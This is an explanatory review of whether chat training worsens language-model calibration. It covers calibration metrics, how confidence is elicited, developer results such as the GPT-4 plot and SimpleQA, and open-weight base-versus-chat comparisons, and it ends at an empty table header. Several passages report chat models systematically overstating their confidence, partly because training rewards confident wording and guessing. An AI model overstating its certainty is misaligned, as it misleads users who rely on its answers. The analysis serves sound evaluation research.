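# Has the calibration penalty of chat-tuned language models narrowed in later generations?

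## What calibration is and how chat training could worsen it

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers build a chatbot on such a model in two stages. They first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since documents contain both patterns.

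The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chat-tuned model, which follows instructions and holds a conversation. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate written examples of good replies. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the comparisons. Many recent systems, called reasoning models, also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before replying.

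Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In 2023 OpenAI published a plot in which GPT-4's confidence tracked its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Whether later models still show that loss depends a good deal on which measure of confidence researchers use, how they score it and what they compare it with.

### Reading a reliability diagram

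A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. If only four out of ten answers given at 70% were right, that would suggest overconfidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single one. One wrong answer at 70% is almost no evidence of poor calibration, because a calibrated model should get about three in ten such answers wrong.

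A reliability diagram groups answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 90% to 100%. Each bin is plotted as a point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. If a model is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence at that confidence level, and a point above it indicates underconfidence.

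The usual calibration diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) warns that it can therefore mislead when some bins hold very few. Chat-tuned models often give nearly all their answers with confidence near the top of the scale, so the rest of the curve may be based on a handful of questions.

### The four scores

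Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are $N$ answers, and bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of them, with mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and share right $\text{acc}_b$. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

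RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, so that large gaps count for more:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right)^2}$$

The Brier score and the confidence gap need no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)$$

The confidence gap is simply mean confidence minus accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

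Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 | 0.13 |
| RMS calibration error | √(0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.10²) | 0.132 |
| Brier score | 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95²) + 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.40² + 0.5 × 0.60²) | 0.2135 |
| Confidence gap | 0.81 − 0.68 | +0.13 |

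ECE and the confidence gap are equal here only because the model is overconfident in both bins. If 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been right (70%), the model would have been underconfident in that bin. ECE would still be 0.13, but the gap would fall to 0.05 because the two errors would partly cancel.

Most of the Brier score in this example comes from uncertainty within the bins, not from miscalibration. An appendix to *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, shows that the Brier score equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus a term for the uncertainty within each bin. In this example, the first part is 0.0175 and the second is 0.196. The second part shrinks only when a model sorts its answers better into sure and unsure ones, or when its accuracy moves away from 50%.

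Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. It still needs a baseline. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test with four answer options, uses 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence each time.

The choice of bins is a matter of preference and varies between studies. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts an equal number of answers in each of ten bins. Many later studies use ten bins of equal width, and some use twenty. ECE figures from two studies can therefore differ a little just because of the binning.

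### Calibrated and still uninformative

A model that reports 70% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has an ECE and RMS calibration error of zero. But its confidence scores can't be used to find the 30 wrong answers, because every answer has the same score.

A second model also gets 70 right. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers at 40% confidence, of which 16 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but anyone who double-checks the 40%-confidence answers will catch 24 of the 30 mistakes.

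What separates these models is discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A coin toss scores 0.5. The first model scores exactly that, and the second scores 0.79. The Brier score also registers the difference, at 0.21 against 0.15. (By that score the first model does worse than ConfidenceBench's random guesser, a reminder that Brier scores at different accuracies do not compare well.)

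So calibration error could fall from one generation to the next because confidence has become more informative, or because confidence that is still uninformative has dropped closer to the model's accuracy.

### Three places to look for a confidence

All of these scores need a number for each answer, and there are three common ways to get one.

**Token-probability confidence** is the probability the model assigns to its answer. This is easy to read on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. It is harder with free text, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to score lower unless one corrects for length. Probability is also split between answers that mean the same thing, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A variant of this method is to show the model a proposed answer,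 ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes when asked, such as "73%". Researchers can collect it from any model that can follow the request, including closed models whose developers do not release token probabilities. It is also closer to what a user sees because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, people and most downstream software get only the generated text.

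**Sampling consistency** is how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws ten answers per question, so seven matching answers would count as 70% confidence. The method takes many times more compute than a single answer. It also assumes that variation between samples reflects uncertainty, so a model that repeats the same misconception in all ten answers scores 100%.

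A model's token probabilities and its stated percentages are different quantities and need not agree. Token probabilities come directly from predicting text, while a stated percentage is generated text, shaped by how people write percentages and by what post-training rewarded. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two across 30 open models and eight classification tasks. The question-level correlation averaged only 0.135. In chat-tuned models, both numbers tended to cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

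Calibration results can differ widely depending on how a model's confidence is measured. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, scored one reasoning model from the Qwen family on 1,500 short factual questions. Its RMS calibration error was 0.778 with stated confidence, 0.700 with the probability of "True" and 0.251 with sampling consistency. Discrimination improved in the same order, with AUROC at 0.559, 0.596 and 0.825.

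*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), however, found that stated confidence was a better guide than sampling in early chat models. On trivia questions, ChatGPT had an ECE of 0.068 by stated confidence and 0.140 by agreement among ten samples. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

Even a single kind of confidence depends on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of fixed answers while changing only the text before them, using five open chat-tuned models and four question sets. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Average ECE was nearly the same (0.309 and 0.308), but it came mostly from underconfidence in the first case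 and overconfidence in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Changing how ECE was computed mattered far less.

### Why chat training might inflate confidence

One reason lies in the objectives of the two training stages. Suppose the training text answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model gives A probability $p$ and B probability $1-p$. Next-token training minimises the average negative log probability, $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. The minimum is at $p = 0.7$, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in the text.

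Suppose next that the model earns one point when a rater approves its answer, and that raters approve of A 70% of the time and of B 30%. If the model answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$. This rises linearly with $p$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, which earns 0.70. Matching the frequencies would earn 0.58. Tian and colleagues likewise explain that reinforcement learning moves probability onto the preferred answer and does not reward the model for matching how often each answer occurs.

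In practice, RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, this raises the model's probability of A from 70% to about 95%, even though A is no more likely to be true than before.

This argument covers token probability and sampling consistency. Stated confidence could also suffer if raters and reward models score some wordings higher than others. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored answers with different wording. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with an added expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. A chat model trained against such scores would learn to drop its hedges. However, the result covers only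 phrasing and a single reward model, and it doesn't show that the chat model would also write "95%" where it should write "70%".

The chat format itself may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat-tuned models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's.

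Chat training need not make models overconfident. A developer could ask the model to state its confidence during training and reward it according to the Brier score, which would encourage calibration. The effect of post-training on confidence depends on what the training rewards, which is a reason to expect differences between developers and between generations.

### The penalty and the absolute level

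The calibration penalty is the calibration error of a chat-tuned model minus that of its own base model, measured the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 in chat-tuned models and 0.191 in base models, a penalty of 0.096.

The calibration penalty differs from the chat-tuned model's absolute calibration error, and one can fall while the other rises. Suppose an older base model has an ECE of 0.04 and its chat version 0.13, while a newer pair scores 0.10 and 0.15. The penalty has narrowed from 0.09 to 0.05, but the newer chat model is worse calibrated than the older one. Users are affected only by the absolute error, but isolating the effect of post-training requires the penalty, which can be measured only with both versions. Developers of most leading closed models don't give outsiders access to the base version.

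Measuring base and chat-tuned models the same way is also hard, because base models do not reliably follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed the base models two worked examples in the prompt, but gave the chat-tuned models a written instruction about the format. Kadavath and colleagues had found that worked examples improve a base model's calibration, so part of a measured penalty could come from the difference in prompts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues addressed this by also running each chat-tuned model on the base model's prompt, without chat formatting.

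A more misleading difference is which confidences go into the average. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can score only the probability the model gave to its chosen option, or the probabilities it gave to all options. In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues use all options for their diagrams but only the most likely one for their ECE figures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compute ECE over all four options.

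A hypothetical model always puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE over chosen answers is 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27. Over all options, a quarter of the entries have that same gap of 0.27. The other three quarters have 1% confidence and are right 10% of the time (assuming the right answer is spread evenly among them), a gap of 0.09. The ECE over all options is the average, 0.135, which is half the ECE over chosen answers.

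Scoring every option can also produce a higher ECE than scoring only the chosen answer. If the tester asks for a separate stated confidence in each option, the numbers need not add up to 100%. A model that writes 90% for every option has an all-options ECE of 0.65, because only one option in four is right. If its chosen answers are right 70% of the time, its chosen-answer ECE is 0.20. There is no general way to convert between the two conventions, so comparing ECEs from studies that used different ones can't show whether calibration has improved. Comparing penalties is safer, provided each penalty is the difference between two ECEs measured under the same convention, but its size still depends on the convention used.

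### Hard tests, easy tests and better models

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this hard-easy effect in eleven language models. They favour a simple explanation, that difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence only weakly, so confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

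Suppose a model's mean confidence is 0.56 plus 0.3 times its accuracy, so that confidence rises only three points for every ten points of accuracy. On a test where it gets 80% right, its confidence is also 80%. On a hard test where it gets 50% right, its confidence is 71%, a gap of +0.21. On an easy test where it gets 95% right, its confidence is 84.5%, a gap of about −0.11. The same model is overconfident, well matched or underconfident depending on how hard the questions are. A test can select heavily for difficulty. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, admitted questions only after leading models of the time had failed on them.

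A newer model that follows the same rule but gets 70% of the hard test right would have a mean confidence of 77%, so the gap would shrink from 0.21 to 0.07. On a chart of generations, this would look like a threefold improvement in calibration, even though the only change is that the newer model answers more questions correctly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that two models' ECEs can differ solely because their accuracies do. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$, and its accuracy $a$ is lower, its ECE is $q - a$. Two models that always report 100% confidence therefore have ECEs of 0.30 and 0.10 if their accuracies are 70% and 90%. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE correlated at −0.67.

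They propose comparing models at equal accuracy, for example by giving extra weight to the stronger model's mistakes until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. When they compared small and large models of the same family this way, the ranking reversed in up to 53% of cases, depending on the setting.

That correction can overshoot. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has an ECE of 0.20 when its results are reweighted to 70% accuracy. A weaker model that assigns 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time still has an ECE of zero. The reversals are good evidence that raw rankings are fragile, but they do not establish that the stronger model's advantage was spurious.

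The hard-easy effect disappears if confidence falls as fast as accuracy does as tasks get harder, and base models may come close to that. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between a base model's accuracy on a task and its calibration error across BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests. If chat training makes confidence less responsive to difficulty, the calibration penalty will be largest on hard tests, and it will seem to shrink on any fixed test as models improve at it.

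## Calibration results published by AI developers since 2022

Anthropic compared a chat-tuned model with its base model in 2022, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 in 2023. The calibration results OpenAI published later cover only chat-tuned models and use different tests and kinds of confidence, so the developers' figures do not form a trend over time.

### Anthropic's base models and a one-number repair

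Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the possible answers by letter, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each letter. In this format, the largest model was well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, on MMLU (an exam-style test covering 57 subjects), and on TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones in almost all cases.

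But good calibration depended on the question format. When the team replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model picked that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got significantly worse. When they asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. A base model's calibration error therefore varies with the format, so the size of a calibration penalty depends partly on which format is used for the baseline.

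The paper includes only one short experiment on chat training. It tested helpful and harmless assistants that Anthropic had trained from the same base models using RLHF. Without adjustment, the assistants' token probabilities were very poorly calibrated on all three tests the team tried, but changing a single number, the temperature, corrected most of the miscalibration.

Temperature flattens or sharpens a probability distribution without changing the order of the options. If the model gives option $i$ the probability $p_i$, the adjusted probability at temperature $T$ is

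$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Values of $T$ above 1 shift probability from the most likely option to the others. If a chat-tuned model puts 92% on one option, 6% on a second and 1% on each of the other two, setting $T = 2.5$ changes these to about 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 on all three tests.

This result implies that RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' confidence, and that their more confident answers were still more reliable. If answers at 99% confidence had been no more reliable than answers at 80%, adjusting a single number would have lowered both figures but could not have put both points on the diagonal. After the adjustment, the points did roughly follow the diagonal. An earlier Anthropic result on gender bias fits this reading, since there too the RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

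The arithmetic of preference training gives one reason to expect such a pattern. With a drift penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy adds the difference in reward between two answers, divided by $\beta$, to the log odds of the better one. Suppose raters approve of each answer exactly as often as the base model would have given it, so that the rewards are $p$ and $1-p$. The new probability $p'$ then satisfies

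$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

When $p$ is not too far from 50%, the first term on the right is close to $2(2p-1)$, so the right-hand side is about $1 + 1/(2\beta)$ times the original log odds. A change of temperature also multiplies the log odds by a constant. With $\beta = 1/3$ the constant is 2.5. Training would then raise 70% to 89% and 90% to 99%, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring them back to 69% and 86%.

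Actual raters may reward a confident tone or approve of a popular misconception. When they do, the shift no longer follows the base model's uncertainty, and no single temperature can undo it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration too much for a single temperature to correct. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted that the shift after RLHF varies, and trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that a single temperature leaves a fair amount of miscalibration uncorrected.

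Calibration learned on one task does not always carry over to another. In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest base model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training only on trivia, the model made predictions that were well calibrated on new trivia questions but uniformly too low on Lambada, a test of completing passages of text. This makes it notable that the same temperature worked on three different tests.

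The repair is of limited use to most people because fitting a temperature requires token probabilities and a set of questions with known answers, which developers have but chatbot users usually don't. It also doesn't change how a model words its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested chat models at the maximum temperature and found that they still used expressions of certainty more often than hedges.

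### The GPT-4 plot

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the calibration penalty widely known with two reliability diagrams for the same part of MMLU, one from before GPT-4's post-training and one from after. For each question, OpenAI binned the probabilities that the model gave to all four answer options.

The base model had an ECE of 0.007, so its points lie almost exactly on the diagonal of the calibration plot. The post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. (OpenAI labelled it "ppo", after proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.) The calibration penalty was therefore 0.067.

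People often correctly describe this as a tenfold increase, but the ratio is so large mainly because the base model's error was close to zero. If the base error had been 0.02 and the penalty the same, the error would have increased a little over fourfold.

The figure of 0.074 also understates the model's error on the answers it chose, because averaging over all four options roughly halves the error. By this rough estimate, GPT-4's chosen answers were overconfident by about 15 percentage points after post-training, compared with one or two points for the base model. The estimate assumes that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel within a bin. If some do, the true figures are higher.

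A drop in accuracy probably does not explain why GPT-4's calibration worsened after post-training. The base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams in the same report, though OpenAI made that comparison on exams such as the bar exam, not on the MMLU questions behind the calibration plot. Post-training also greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, even though it made the model's token probabilities less trustworthy on the MMLU questions.

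The plot's caption does not state how many questions OpenAI used, how it chose them, or what prompt it gave each version. The plot also compares only the start and the end of post-training, so it cannot separate the effect of imitating written examples from the effect of preference training.

It is also unclear whether the second diagram measures a belief at all. Preference training pushes a model towards always giving its best answer, so a token probability near 100% may describe how likely the model is to say A, not how likely A is to be right. Software that treats token probabilities as confidence would go wrong here, but the same model might still write "80%" if asked how confident it is.

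### Asking for a confidence in words

Tian and colleagues, an academic team, tested this possibility on chat models of the same generation: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models answered in free text, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether each answer matched the reference.

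For the closed models, the paper compares stated confidence with sampling consistency, although it presents the result as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. The team had no access to these models' token probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer. In each table cell, the first number is the ECE from the ten samples, and the second is the ECE when the model gives one guess with a percentage.

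| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Stated confidence did better in 12 of the 15 cases, and all three exceptions involve Claude models. The evidence for Claude is a little weaker than the rest because the team sampled Claude with its default setting, which discards the least likely tokens. This makes the ten samples agree more often than they would if drawn from the model's full probabilities.

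Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often cut the calibration error much further. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056 and GPT-3.5's from 0.234 to 0.065. Discrimination, measured by how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are discarded, hardly changed, going from 0.843 to 0.815 for GPT-4 and from 0.744 to 0.763 for GPT-3.5. Considering alternatives therefore mostly lowered the stated probabilities towards the models' accuracy, without making the models much better at telling their good answers from their bad ones.

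These results suggest that chat training leaves a model with some information about which of its answers to trust, even where ten samples no longer show it. When GPT-4 described its confidence in words such as "likely", it chose markedly less confident words on TruthfulQA than on the two sets of ordinary factual questions. Its stated percentages also distinguished correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA much better than sampling did, at 0.622 against 0.462. Together with Anthropic's temperature repair, this suggests that a large part of the damage lies in how the model turns its uncertainty into probabilities over answers.

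However, Tian and colleagues did not ask any base model for a percentage, so their results cannot show whether stated confidence escaped the penalty. They did compare token probabilities from the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, and found that RLHF generally worsened calibration. GPT-4's ECE of 0.350 on TruthfulQA is also poor. The prompt mattered about as much as the choice of method. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its percentage in a second reply, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131, nearly as high as with sampling.

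The team also fitted a temperature to each kind of confidence, much as Anthropic had done. This improved the calibration of GPT-4's sampling consistency less than the 2022 result would suggest, with ECE falling only from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA. One likely reason is that ten samples give only a coarse estimate of probability. If all ten agree, the estimate is 100%, which no temperature can lower. Token probabilities would have distinguished between 97% and 99.9%.

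### SimpleQA and the overstatement of confidence

OpenAI's next substantial calibration results came in October 2024, with a new test called SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One example is who received a particular engineering award in 2010. OpenAI kept only questions that two people, working independently, answered the same way, and it estimates that about 3% of these are still faulty.

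OpenAI plotted stated confidence against accuracy for GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The prompt, which *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reproduces, asked for a best guess and a percentage confidence. All four models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it, with accuracy well below the stated percentage. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

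These curves show overconfidence, but neither publication gives an ECE to measure its size. OpenAI's method of selecting questions also makes overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary sample. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

Such a filter can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. For example, the model might answer 100 questions with 90% confidence and get 90 right. The writers keep the ten it misses, plus 30 it gets right because some similar model missed them. The model's confidence on these 40 questions is still 90%, but its accuracy is now 75%, a 15-point gap created entirely by the filter.

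Wei and colleagues partly addressed the worry about a selection effect by testing Claude models, which were not used to choose the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined to answer 35.0%, so the questions are hard for other developers' models too. The result does not rule out a selection effect, since models trained on similar text tend to share mistakes, and the team did not publish calibration curves for Claude.

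Accuracy may also explain much of the larger models' calibration advantage. In the main test, GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and o1-preview 42.7%, while GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% and o1-mini 8.1%. If GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same average confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 30 points wider for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini attempted 99% of the questions, so it would have needed an average confidence of about 9% to be calibrated. The ranking is consistent with larger models assessing themselves better, but isn't strong evidence that they do.

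For the second plot, the team asked each model the same question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with how often that answer was right. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so its answer frequencies were close to well calibrated, and much better calibrated than its stated percentages. Wei and colleagues do not report such a match for the other three models, but they again rank GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview above o1-mini for calibration.

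Some of o1-preview's good calibration result could come from how the team counted answers. They grouped samples by matching text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Splitting one answer into several lowers its measured frequency, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is.

OpenAI's result for o1-preview is the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found for most of their models. Besides the difference in text matching (Tian and colleagues merged answers with the same meaning), the kind of question probably matters. A model that never learned who won an obscure award is likely to give a different name each time, and the disagreement between its samples is a sign that it is guessing. A popular misconception, however, tends to appear in every sample. This fits the results of Tian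 and colleagues, in which sampling did worst on TruthfulQA for every model.

Other researchers have since used OpenAI's stated-confidence test on more models. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) found the same ordering among the OpenAI models. In the Qwen2.5 family, calibration improved steadily with size, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every model in the study was overconfident whenever it stated confidence above 50%.

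*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adapted the SimpleQA prompt for a collection of questions that elicit false answers from models. Models from different families consistently reported high confidence in their wrong answers. They reported near-zero confidence almost only when they had already written that they did not know, so the confidence score added little to the written answer. This is a failure of discrimination as well as calibration, and lowering all the percentages would not fix it. Because the questions were chosen to study errors, the result does not give a fair estimate of how often a typical user would encounter the problem.

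SimpleQA therefore provides some evidence of how overconfident chat models were in late 2024, but none about the penalty, because OpenAI did not plot the base versions. The curves also omit GPT-4. Even a rough comparison with the 2023 plot would involve different models, tests and kinds of confidence.

### Model reports without calibration figures

Developers usually publish a technical report or system card with test results and safety findings when they release a major model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for calibration metrics in the reports that followed GPT-4's. It lists 29 documents from ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and found none that measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

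The survey is part of an argument that calibration should be a standard measurement, which could have biased it, but it names every document so that anyone can check the claim. The list runs up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. It does not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 reports, so it doesn't show whether developers have resumed publishing calibration results for their newest models.

Some of the 29 reports give accuracy on SimpleQA but omit calibration, although the original SimpleQA paper includes a method for measuring it. A developer that already runs SimpleQA would only need to ask the model for its confidence in each answer, as a percentage, and compare it with the grade.

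Hu and colleagues blame competition for higher scores on prominent benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly argue that training improves what developers measure, and that developers generally don't measure calibration. They add that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by always guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

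In the SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues described an alternative scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and zero for a refusal, and subtracts $k$ points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $k/(k+1)$. With $k = 9$, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A model that cannot tell a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance will do badly under this rule, so developers competing for the top score would have a reason to improve calibration. None of the models in the SimpleQA paper got 90% of its attempted answers right.

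Hu and colleagues reject the argument that developers need not address calibration because it will improve as models become more capable. They cite a 2025 study by Steven Cao, Gregory Valiant and Percy Liang, which covered models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones were no better calibrated, because errors built up at about the same rate across model sizes as the models generated text. Larger models did better in the results from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these don't necessarily contradict the study. Anthropic and OpenAI scored short answers as right or wrong, while Cao and his co-authors measured how errors accumulate over a generated text. Neither the study nor the developers' results show what happens to calibration when a developer changes its post-training from one generation to the next.

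A few calibration results appear outside the release reports, including those from SimpleQA and BrowseComp. BrowseComp, OpenAI's 2025 test of whether a model can find obscure facts by searching the web, also asked models for a confidence with each answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart by other researchers, used the same method. It found that the calibration error of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was 59% when the model answered directly and 65% when it could search, and notes that OpenAI had seen the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that a model becomes more confident when it finds a page that seems to support its answer, whether or not the page is right.

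Outside groups have since taken over much of the calibration testing of newer models. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test with 300 verified questions about Korea, reports calibration error and accuracy for every model, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scale AI, a data company, earlier tested o1 and o3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Why outsiders cannot calculate the penalty

Outsiders test the released chat models. If OpenAI had published only the second GPT-4 diagram, readers could not have known that almost all of the calibration error it showed came from post-training.

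An outsider who wants to repeat OpenAI's comparison for a closed model faces two obstacles. The smaller one is that many developers do not release token probabilities for their chat models. The outsider can instead estimate the probability of an answer by sampling repeatedly, but a precise estimate takes many samples. If a model's true probability of giving an answer is 70%, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 14 percentage points. With 100 samples, the standard error is still nearly 5 points, and sampling every question in SimpleQA 100 times would require 432,600 answers per model.

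The larger obstacle arises when outsiders cannot run the base model, because sampling from the chat version does not show how well calibrated the model was before post-training. Another developer's base model is a poor substitute because it was trained on different text and its predictions are uncertain on different questions. An older base model from the same developer has the same drawback, and using one would also make it hard to separate the effects of better pretraining from those of chat training.

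Using stated confidence does not get around this obstacle, because the base model would also have to give a percentage. Only developers can fill the gap, and Hu and colleagues ask only that they resume publishing calibration curves with each release. To track the penalty, developers would also have to include a curve for the base model, using the same questions and scoring. Until they do, evidence on whether the penalty has narrowed has to come from developers that release both the base and chat-tuned versions of a model for anyone to run.

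## Open-weight models measured before and after chat training

Some developers release a model's weights both before and after chat training. Outside researchers can measure the calibration penalty directly only by comparing the two versions. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, an early example from 2023, attributed most of the penalty to instruction tuning and to training on synthetic data. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 made the same comparison with newer models.

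### Six pairs on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which Alibaba and Google released in 2025. They took a smaller and a larger model from each family and read the probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU questions. The base models received a plain prompt ending in "Answer:". The chat-tuned models received the same prompt in one run and a properly formatted conversation in another. The table gives the ECE for each set-up. The penalty is the chat-tuned model's ECE in the conversation format minus the base model's ECE, calculated before rounding.

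| Model | Base | Chat-tuned, no chat format | Chat-tuned, chat format | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
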